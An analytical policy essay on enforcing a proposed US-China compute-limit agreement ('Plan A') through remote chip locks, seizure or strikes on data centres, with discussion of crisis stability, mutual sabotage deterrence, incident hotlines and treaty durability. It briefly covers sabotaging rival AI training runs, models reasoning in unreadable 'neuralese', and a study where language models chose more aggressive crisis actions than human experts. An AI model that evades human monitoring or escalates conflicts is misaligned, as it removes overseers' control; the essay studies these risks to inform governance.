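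However, no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a broader and vaguer version, in which Xi called on the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower and clearer understanding in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

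An automatic suspension might be compatible with the 2026 understanding, because stopping chips by withholding a continue message involves no weapons. The parties could make suspension the default, so that permission lapsed each day unless officials renewed it. If a government hesitated, the chips would then stop. But Beijing might well regard the shutdown of its whole AI economy as a hostile act, whatever the method, so the parties should write down which automatic steps they accept. They could let software suspend a single site and require a person to approve anything larger.

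Human approval could become a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An official with an hour to judge a suspected violation in 2040, using evidence that only AI systems could analyse in time, would face the same pressure.

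## Preventing a response from becoming a war

A government that punishes a violation may intend to stop at the data centres, but whether it can stop there also depends on how the owner and the host react and on whether anyone dies.

### How enforcement could spread

A data centre's owner might resist enforcement. If China sent troops to an American site in Mongolia, American troops could hardly reach it, but Washington could threaten Chinese ships or bases elsewhere until China withdrew. Putting a site where its owner can't defend it makes a local battle less likely, but it may shift the confrontation to a place where both sides have large forces.

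The host country could also end up fighting. Mongolian border guards might fire on a Chinese column if nobody had told them to let it through. Mongolia's constitution bars foreign troops from entering unless a law allows it, so parliament would have to pass such a law in advance, and a later parliament could repeal it. In Canada, if Chinese operators failed to destroy their chips before Canadian police arrived, Beijing might consider using missiles to destroy the chips. Canada belongs to NATO, whose members have agreed to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all.

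A strike that killed foreign staff would make it harder for leaders to back down. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government apologised and blamed faulty maps. Crowds in China attacked American diplomatic buildings, and the Chinese government suspended military contacts, but the two governments agreed on compensation before the end of the year. A dispute over a strike on a data centre would be harder to settle, because the strike would be deliberate and could kill dozens of technicians.

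One side might also attack early, even if nobody has broken the agreement, because it expects to lose its data centres anyway.

### Crisis stability

Strategists call a crisis stable if neither side gains by attacking first, even when it fears an attack. In Schelling's example of an unstable crisis, a householder meets a burglar at night and both have guns. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

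Nuclear powers made a first strike less tempting by building forces that could survive one. A missile submarine at sea can fire back after the bases at home are destroyed, so its government doesn't have to act on the first warning. Plan A's data centres look like the opposite of a survivable force, because they are valuable, immobile and deliberately exposed.

However, a state could still retaliate after losing its data centres. If China destroyed every American data centre in Mongolia, the US could still use police, missiles or locks against the Chinese ones in Canada, so striking first wouldn't protect China's sites. The continue message also discourages a first strike. Each exposed chip needs both governments' signatures to keep running, so a state that bombed its rival's signing centre would soon stop its own exposed chips.

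This protection has gaps. The state that moves first may capture working chips or have broken its own locks in advance. It may also gain a head start, which would matter more each year as compute grew. An owner that expects to lose its data centres within hours risks little by using them for a forbidden project. And if AI systems came to run a country's cyber defences, destroying its data centres would weaken its ability to retaliate after all.

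A simple calculation shows how much these gaps matter. Let *V* be what a state gets if neither side moves, *F* what it gets if it moves first, and *L* what it gets if its rival does. If the state thinks its rival will attack with probability *q*, it does better by moving first when

*q* > (*V* − *F*) ÷ (*V* − *L*).

The values in the table are invented.

| Case | *V* | *F* | *L* | Moves first if *q* exceeds |
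|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving first gains little | 60 | 15 | 10 | 90% |
| Moving first gains something | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% |
| Moving first gains a lot | 60 | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| The agreement is worth less | 40 | 30 | 10 | 33% |

In the first case, a state would wait unless it was almost certain of an attack. In the third case, a precaution could start the war. If each side saw a 15 per cent chance that the other would attack, both would wait. But if the US then placed its bombers on alert and China raised its estimate to 25 per cent, China would do better by attacking first. American officials who foresaw this would have a reason to attack before China did.

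Designers can lower *F* by making captured chips useless and letting permissions expire quickly. They can also spread out the means of punishment, so that a state that waits doesn't lose the ability to respond. The last row suggests that trade disputes could make an attack more likely, because a state that gets less from the agreement needs less provocation.

### Sabotage without an agreement

The same danger exists even if the two countries never sign an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the US and China already live under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

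According to the paper, states have reason to stop a rival from racing towards superintelligence. If the rival loses control of it, every other state is in danger, and if the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate them. They also have many ways to stop the project. Hackers can corrupt a training run, and a blackmailed employee can tamper with the data. The owner can't currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. By the paper's estimate, building underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

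A state should therefore expect sabotage whenever any rival finds its project too dangerous. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this could hold back a race without long treaty negotiations, if each government recognises the situation. They don't expect MAIM to replace nuclear deterrence, and they don't want the standoff to last for decades.

Their escalation ladder runs from spying to general hostilities. The table sets it beside the nearest measures in a compute agreement.

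| Rung | What the attacker does | Nearest measure in an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reads developers' messages, hacks their phones | Inspections and published research |
| Covert sabotage | Steals model weights, makes chips fail more often | None |
| Overt sabotage | Deletes code, launches cyberattacks on data centres or power plants | Withholding continue messages |
| Physical attack | Strikes a data centre or its power plant | Seizing or destroying one site |
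| Wider hostilities | Attacks many data centres, threatens targets unrelated to AI | Destroying all exposed compute |

Plan A's full punishment would thus be at the highest level of escalation. An agreement might make such an attack lawful, but the attack would still resemble a war in scale.

Hendrycks and colleagues also advise states to build large data centres in remote places, as nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack wouldn't endanger cities. However, this may make an attack easier to order. A remote site also needs its own power station. If a Mongolian site shared a coal plant that heats a city, a strike on the plant in January could kill far more people than a strike on the chips.

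The paper also recommends that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. It recommends that inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary customer services, perhaps with AI systems that examine the code on site and report only whether it complies. It also mentions a joint off-switch, which would bring MAIM close to Plan A.

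### The main objections to MAIM

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to follow each other's progress than MAIM's proponents admit. A rival can see a large data centre but not a better algorithm, so it might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

The paper's answer is that AI companies are easy to spy on. It claims that at most of them a spy would need only an unknown flaw in Slack, the office messaging program, or in the iPhone. It adds that governments could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. The claim about spying may have been true of ordinary companies in 2025, but a government that wanted to hide a project would take researchers' phones away. The argument about inspections is stronger, although accepting it means giving up the claim that MAIM can work without negotiation.

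In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises another objection, that deterrence needs clear red lines drawn early enough to leave time for a response. Under MAIM, a state crosses the line when a rival decides that the risk is unacceptable, and the state may learn this only when the sabotage begins.

An escalation ladder lists responses, but a developer also needs to know which acts would provoke them. A clear ladder doesn't settle that, even if each state's readiness to use it is common knowledge, as Hendrycks and his co-authors want. The clearest candidate for such an act in their paper is fully autonomous AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". Companies will probably hand research over to AI one task at a time, so a rival would still have to choose when to act.

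The risk of retaliation is the most serious objection. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, doubt that states could keep such attacks limited. One reply is that physical strikes are probably unnecessary, because some cyberattacks leave few traces and cause little diplomatic damage, and because training runs often go wrong anyway, which gives a saboteur cover.

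That reply conflicts with the advice on clarity. If a company blames a failed training run on a software fault, its government won't learn that the rival will enforce a red line. A government that expects sabotage may make the opposite and more dangerous mistake of retaliating for an ordinary fault.

History also gives some reason for doubt. The paper notes that the US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it never did so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The paper's example of successful sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Both cases offer little evidence of what would happen if one nuclear power attacked a project that another considers vital.

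Even a successful attack might not delay the project for long. If a country's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and an attack destroys 90 per cent of it, the country can replace what it lost in about eight months, as long as its suppliers survive. The attacker would have to strike again, and each strike would risk war.

### What prior consent adds

A compute agreement would help with several of these problems. The owner would know in advance what counts as a violation, and the host would have agreed to allow entry. Inspectors could collect evidence openly. The rival could also punish a violation without attacking the owner's homeland, at least where the exposed data centres were concerned.

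The agreement couldn't cover a hidden project in Nevada or Inner Mongolia. If inspectors found one and its owner refused to close it, the rival could take the exposed sites as a penalty, but stopping the project itself would require the kind of sabotage that MAIM describes. The punished state could still retaliate despite the agreement. A state that denies breaking the rules will regard the punishment as an unprovoked attack.

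Cyprus shows the risk of agreeing to intervention in advance. When the island became independent in 1960, a treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey the right to act, alone if necessary, to restore the constitutional order it had created. In July 1974 officers backed by Greece's military government overthrew the Cypriot president. Turkey cited the treaty and invaded. It then occupied more than a third of the island, and its troops are still there. The treaty stated the purpose of an intervention but set no limits on the number of troops, where they could go or how long they could stay.

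A Chinese right of entry into Mongolia would need all of those limits. Its terms could specify the sites, the roads to them and the maximum size of the force, and require the troops to leave within days. Mongolia and the US could then recognise an invasion as soon as China broke one of these terms.

### What war games have tested

*Intelligence Rising* is one of several exercises that researchers have run on AI races and US-China crises. Players act for governments and AI companies over years of imagined AI progress. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on 43 of these games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). They report that races were destabilising and that players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity was important, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The facilitators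 based these findings on observation and didn't run matched games with and without a particular safeguard to test its effect.

Max Lamparth and colleagues used a more controlled design in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They gave teams drawn from 214 national security experts a fictional US-China crisis and compared their choices with those of language models. The choices were broadly similar, but the models' could be more aggressive and were strongly affected by changes in the scenario. This is a reason for caution about automatic punishment, though the crisis was military and didn't involve a compute limit.

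The AI Futures Project also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario that preceded Plan A. The exercises helped it work out a plausible story, so they are weak evidence about how often a crisis would escalate.

None of these exercises was designed to test strikes on data centres or their seizure under an agreement, and no published game appears to have done so. A useful game would give American and Chinese teams the same ambiguous alarm and vary one condition at a time, such as whether staff are in the building or whether a remote lock is available. It should also include a team playing Mongolia, the host, whose decision to open or close the border could change the other teams' choices.

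### Safeguards at the sites

Remote shutdown should come before force because it kills nobody and needs no troops. The agreement could forbid entry or attack until the rival has withheld its continue messages and inspectors have confirmed that the chips are still running. Force would then be unnecessary in most disputes.

If the lock fails, the rival should warn people to leave before it strikes. It would need to strike only if the chips were still running, so the violator could keep computing during the notice period. By the earlier estimates, twelve hours would be about 3 per cent of the time the violator needs for an intelligence explosion in 2033, and 86 per cent in 2040.

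Keeping people out of the buildings avoids this choice. At the fault rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, a site with a million chips would have about 250 chip faults a day. If technicians came once a month, fewer than 1 per cent of the chips would be out of service by the time they arrived. Leaks and electrical fires need a quicker response, but a small crew living some distance away could handle them. The drawback for Plan A is that nobody would be in the building to destroy the chips before soldiers arrived, so the owner would have to rely on the locks. An empty site is also easier for a government to attack, whether or not it has a good reason.

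An agreed penalty list can help the owner tell a punishment from the start of a war. Before acting, the rival would say which site it was closing, under which rule, and what forces it would use. In 1988, the US and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. But a punishment might have to follow an alarm within hours, leaving less time for notice than a test launch planned long in advance.

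The governments need a hotline to send these notices, and someone has to answer it. China suspended military communications with the US in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries agreed to restore military communications in November 2023 but have used them little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A compute agreement could discourage either government from ignoring calls by making an unanswered call grounds for suspending a site.

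### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The two governments have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, after a poor start. At their meeting near San Francisco in 2023, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden's officials discussed a "red phone" for AI. When delegations met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and raised export controls instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Interest revived in May 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

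On 20 September the US proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026) reported. Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed on the notification channel and a regular dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a passage from each country's text. The two passages are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it AI. Neither mentions data centres, compute or penalties.

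Officials still have to work out how the channel would operate. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche notes that it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that an attack wasn't deliberate if American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure.

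Chinese negotiators appear to want firm rules. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the next round of US-China AI talks to cover how to grade risks, which incidents to report and how quickly. It also asked what should happen to a side that fails to report. Any consequence the two sides agreed on would be a first, very small penalty.

Military officials are working on a separate arrangement, and their new working group on crisis communication first met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. At the Shenzhen summit that produced the understanding on human control, Trump told reporters that he favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" but that he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

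Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent chaired the first round of the US-China AI dialogue in September. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the second round, but whether the two sides met as planned is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

These arrangements fall far short of the safeguards Plan A would need. The channel is meant for accidents, which both sides have some interest in explaining. Under a compute agreement, it would also need to carry accusations and notices of punishment, when one side may be lying. The governments could build on the channel by agreeing on response times and running drills, neither of which requires a compute limit. There is no sign of talks on remote locks, evacuation notice or rules for entering a data centre. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP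 that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Washington may not want the sites abroad. After the Shenzhen summit, Sputnik Türkiye's *ABD Başkanı Trump* (2026) quoted Trump as saying that the US would not allow AI data centres outside the country. Taken literally, this would rule out an American data centre in Mongolia. But the source is a Russian state outlet's Turkish translation, and the remark conflicts with the American campus under way in Abu Dhabi, so he may have meant something narrower.

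## Keeping the agreement in force for years

Plan A has to hold for about ten years. Friedman cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, which designed the plan, of a 48 per cent chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired in that time. A constant risk would be about 6 per cent a year, which gives a 23 per cent chance of failure before 2034. The other 25 percentage points fall in later years, when the stock of compute is at least 500 times its 2030 level.

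*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, describes breakdown as a bigger danger than cheating. It puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the parties to act, at around 20 per cent. These are personal estimates, but people promoting a plan have little reason to exaggerate its chance of failure.

### What changes after signature

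Some of the risk comes from changes that nobody has to cause on purpose.

| Change | Condition of enforcement it weakens | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Chips improve | Detection, because the same compute needs less space and power | Rate every new chip in H100-equivalents before it goes on sale |
| Algorithms need less compute | Detection, because dangerous work fits under old thresholds | Lower the thresholds on a schedule |
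| Hidden chips gain value | Reach, because the punisher can't touch them | Search again, set a new baseline and offer an amnesty |
| The economy comes to depend on exposed sites | Willingness to punish | Keep essential services running after a punishment |
| Leaders change | Willingness to punish, or to stay in the deal | Domestic laws and constant contact between officials |

More efficient chips make hidden sites harder to find because they use less power. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about 67 megawatts today, but would draw under 7 if chips became ten times as efficient. Inspectors must also count chips more exactly as the total stock grows. To rule out a hidden site of that size, they must account for 99.5 per cent of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, but 99.995 per cent of a stock of 2 billion.

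Any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. In MIRI's draft treaty, the threshold for banning a training run is a hundred times the threshold for monitoring one. If new algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, then after a little over four years a run below the monitoring threshold could achieve what a run at the ban threshold achieves now. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to 1.7-fold a year, reaching that point would take more than eight years.

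Regular reviews could lower the thresholds, but a state that benefits from a loose threshold could block the change. It would be safer to lower them automatically each year unless both governments agreed to wait. But the thresholds can't keep falling indefinitely. If they fell 1.7-fold a year, MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents would drop to a single chip after about five years, and inspectors would then be dealing with ordinary universities and small firms.

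The same improvement makes hidden chips more useful. Suppose 9 per cent of them fail each year, as in the earlier example of a seized data centre without spare parts. If each remaining chip does 1.7 times as much useful work as the year before, the hidden project's total output still grows by about 55 per cent a year. Inspectors would therefore have to keep searching long after the first count. An amnesty could help because a new leader may be willing to admit what a predecessor hid. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had continued a biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned it.

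The parties could keep the threat of punishment credible as the economy changes by increasing the computing capacity that would survive it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests adding chips with a safe model's weights built into the circuits, so that they can run only that model. If hospitals and payment systems used these chips, a government could destroy the exposed data centres without shutting down basic services. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips could run nothing else and that the surviving models would be of little help in a new AI race.

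Leaders' support is harder to maintain. A deal signed in 2030 would face American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, and Xi Jinping is already 73. Friedman wants domestic legislation that can survive a change of leader. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, as American and Soviet officials were during the Second World War. But that alliance depended on a common enemy and fell apart soon after Germany's defeat. Ten years without an AI disaster could likewise make uncontrolled AI seem like less of a common threat.

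### The balance between the US and China

In his critique for Forethought, Davidson also worries that Plan A would strengthen China. China would nearly catch up in compute and algorithms, so if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed anything, the US would start a race in a worse position than before it signed. Even if both sides carried out the threat, the US would regain its lead in compute but not in algorithms. Davidson thinks China could well end up dominant, and one dictator might then rule the world. He still expects Plan A to reduce the danger of an AI takeover by much more than it increases this one.

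The reply is that China would have little reason to sign without these gains. Alexander argues that China is losing the race, so it would gain from an enforced tie. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the plan designers' answer to another critic, takes the same view and expects Beijing to see this as AI becomes more capable and the US stays ahead.

Beijing may not think it is losing. A critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other fields. One of the scenario's authors replied that if China did catch up, the US would have more reason to want a deal. That may be true, but both governments need to want a deal at the same time. Friedman suspects they won't, because the concessions that attract Beijing are the ones Washington is most likely to reject.

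The US and China can both accept the same terms only if neither expects to do better by racing. Suppose winning the race is worth 100, and losing it or suffering a disaster is worth 0. If *d* is the chance of disaster, and *p* and *q* are the chances that the US and China each give themselves of winning if there is no disaster, the US expects 100(1 − *d*)*p* from racing and China expects 100(1 − *d*)*q*. A deal that divides 100 between them can satisfy both only if (1 − *d*)(*p* + *q*) is at most 1. In the table, the US gives itself an 80 per cent chance and China gives itself 40 per cent. These add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one country is overconfident.

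| Chance of disaster | US needs at least | China needs at least | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 36 | Nothing |
| 25% | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 40% | 48 | 24 | 28 |

Plan A would give the US 64 per cent of the two countries' combined computing power in 2040 and China 36 per cent. If each country's share measured what it gets from the deal, both would accept the split at a 25 per cent chance of disaster, but the US would refuse it at 10 per cent. Washington would therefore accept near-parity only if it greatly feared the race, and that fear would have to last. If several quiet years persuaded both governments that the danger had never been above 10 per cent, they could no longer agree on terms, even though neither had cheated.

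Unequal growth could also upset the balance. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the US would pull ahead ninefold in ten years. Plan A would cap growth to prevent this. But a fixed ratio can cause resentment. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set the battleship tonnage of the US, Britain and Japan at 5:5:3. Many Japanese naval officers objected to the lower figure, and in December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave. A compute agreement could instead set a formula for adjusting the shares at each review, which would give the weaker side a reason to wait for the next one.

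### A third AI power

Other countries would also catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Alexander thinks including other countries isn't strictly necessary, because none can do much with AI by itself. That may be true at first, but by Davidson's figures they would hold 45 per cent of the world's compute in 2040.

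Suppose Europe had reached the frontier, with half its data centres within American reach and half within Chinese reach. If Europe broke the agreement and only the US responded, half of Europe's compute would survive. The fivefold rule implies that halving compute makes an intelligence explosion only 1.6 times slower, so one that would have taken 15 days in 2033 would take 24.

In Davidson's worst case, China and Europe cheat together. The US could then destroy the Chinese data centres in Canada and the half of Europe's data centres within its reach. The other half would keep running under Chinese protection, and China could destroy the American data centres in Mongolia.

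Remote locks would handle a third power better than placing data centres within rivals' reach. If European chips needed messages from both Washington and Beijing to keep running, either government could stop all of them. But each new power adds another government that could cut off compute by mistake or as blackmail. With five powers, every chip would need permission from four foreign governments. If each government had a 1 per cent chance a year of refusing without good cause, an owner would have about a 4 per cent chance a year of losing its compute.

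MIRI's draft treaty is meant to bring other countries in before they become strong in AI. The US and China would be the first members of a small executive council, which could admit others later. Countries that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure, and those that refused could face sanctions and visa bans. These incentives would work best while the US and China were still far ahead.

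### Two agreements that ended

New START came into force in 2011 and limited the US and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each from 2018. Each side could carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, and together they carried out more than 300. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let American inspectors return, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. Russia said it would stay within the limits, but American inspectors could not check. The treaty expired in February 2026.

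Inspections ended because of a pandemic and a war, without any dispute over the number of warheads. Each country could still count the other's missile silos by satellite, but satellites can't show what a chip is computing. A compute agreement would need a rule that chips stop running when inspectors can't enter, whatever the reason.

New START also shows that a formal treaty can help an agreement survive a change of president. The US Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, after President Obama promised heavy spending on nuclear weapons. It remained in force under Donald Trump, who disliked it, and Joe Biden extended it in 2021, two days before it would have expired. But its text allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the United States and Russia failed to negotiate a successor in that time.

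The Iran nuclear deal had weaker political support. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. Obama never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, so Trump could withdraw on his own authority. He did so in May 2018, little more than two years after the deal took effect, even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Good inspection results can't save an agreement if one side's new leader rejects its terms, so Beijing would have reason to doubt that an American president's commitment would last beyond the next election.

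Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal, then exceeded them in steps and in 2021 reduced inspectors' access. The damage took years to build up because enriching uranium is slow. Under Plan A, two rivals with intact data centres could be racing the day one of them withdrew.

The Iran deal's procedure for restoring sanctions is worth copying. If a participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no country could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. A compute agreement could also make the stricter outcome the default, though that outcome would have to take effect much faster.

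Notice periods also need a different design. New START required three months' notice of withdrawal, but Russia avoided giving it by declaring a suspension, which the treaty did not provide for. In 2033, three months would be long enough for six intelligence explosions in a row. A state that wanted to leave a compute agreement should therefore have to give up its new compute before its obligations ended. Both governments would first withhold their continue messages from all chips built since the deal. Inspectors would then watch the owners destroy those chips, and the limits would lapse only after that. But having to give up so much compute to leave would tempt a dissatisfied government to stay in and cheat.

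### Designs that rely less on seizure

Other proposals avoid placing data centres within the rival's reach.

| Design | Ease of checking | Main cost | If the agreement ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Hard, because inspectors must follow what chips do | Both economies are exposed to destruction | New chips must be destroyed first |
| Destroy an agreed share of chips | Easy to watch, if the total is known | Valuable chips | Fabs can replace them |
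| Freeze hardware, advance software slowly | Easy for fabs, hard for software | Lost growth and possibly less readable AI | The race starts with few extra chips |
| Gather chips at home under inspection | Moderate for chips, hard for research | No more powerful AI for years | Owners regain full use of their chips at once |

The simplest design has each side destroy an agreed share of its chips once AI reaches a certain level. Inspectors can watch the chips being destroyed without needing to know what they were computing. During the START reductions of the 1990s, the US cut up B-52 bombers and left the pieces outdoors for Russian satellites to see. But inspectors also need to know how many chips there were. If they miss a share *h* and the state destroys a share *d* of the rest, it keeps 1 − *d*(1 − *h*). With 5 per cent missing, a state that should be left with 50 per cent of its chips keeps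 52.5 per cent, which hardly matters, but one that should be left with 10 per cent keeps 14.5 per cent, almost half as much again. Outside estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 have differed by as much as 50 per cent, so a deep cut would need much better records.

Destroying a smaller share of the chips is easier to check but would slow an intelligence explosion less. Destroying half would slow it only 1.6-fold, compared with fivefold for 90 per cent. At 2025 prices, destroying 90 per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents would cost about $560 billion. Working fabs could replace these chips within months, so the parties would have to repeat the destruction or limit production.

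If a deal based on Davidson's hardware freeze collapsed, the race would begin with roughly the chips that existed when the deal was signed. A freeze would also be easier to reverse than a build-up, since governments could allow more chips later without having to destroy valuable property. A staff member at Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, proposed something similar in response to the AI Futures Project's announcement and guessed that tight compute limits alone might gain 15 to 30 years.

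The freeze has two main drawbacks. The first is that developers with a fixed amount of compute may turn to "neuralese", in which models reason in internal numbers that people can't read, whereas more compute would let them use large models that reason in readable text. The second is that software leaks more easily than chips. The estimates in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* imply that covert projects could use about 38 per cent of all progress if research were public and half of the progress came from algorithms. That share would rise to 67 per cent if all progress came from algorithms, or fall to 14 per cent if companies also kept their research strictly secret. Davidson suggests designing the legal software to run badly on covert projects' hardware, or to need more compute than they have.

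Even a freeze would require chip factories to keep running, because chips fail. If 9 per cent of 20 million chips failed each year, factories would have to make 1.8 million replacements, and inspectors would have to see an old chip destroyed for each new one.

MIRI's design keeps chips in their owners' countries but gathers them in monitored data centres. Existing AI services could continue, but the parties would ban large training runs and research towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think the research ban is enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. The ban would restrict researchers far more than Plan A does. If the agreement ended, each owner could expel the inspectors and use all its chips immediately, although it would start with less advanced AI and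 algorithms than under Plan A.

One of Plan A's authors thinks the risk of breakdown makes a complete halt worse than Plan A, because a halt would use up political support without getting much safety research from better AI. But that argument depends on Plan A's method of destroying compute working when needed. Davidson's freeze is a safer starting point for governments that doubt it would. They could gradually allow new chips as the locks and inspections proved reliable, and a failure in the first few years would leave far fewer chips to destroy.

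### Political will in late 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. The US and China have since agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and both have endorsed human control of military AI, but neither step limits compute.

Much American policy, including the chip controls and supply-chain declaration of November 2026, still aims at staying ahead. Trump has reportedly said that AI data centres must stay in the United States. Even IFP, which supports work on verification, recommends extending the American lead in AI. Friedman points out that a president who changed course would still need Congress for new laws and money. The companies that own the data centres could also sue.

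The main obstacle in Beijing may be that leaders don't share the plan's premise. Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy rather than build artificial general intelligence. China might then give up little by accepting a ban on superintelligence. But a government that doesn't expect superintelligence has little reason to admit American inspectors or put its data centres in Canada. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control.

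Kokotajlo now thinks that the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to the 80,000 Hours summary of his interview. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American work, so slowing American work would slow China too. This plan would not require foreign data centres or Beijing's trust. But if China continued at its own pace, MIRI's estimate suggests that a complete American pause would use up the US lead in about six months.

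Plan A leaves the decision to the president elected in 2028, so attitudes could change before then. Even if they do, the technology may not be ready. Friedman reports that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring either has not started or is not on track.
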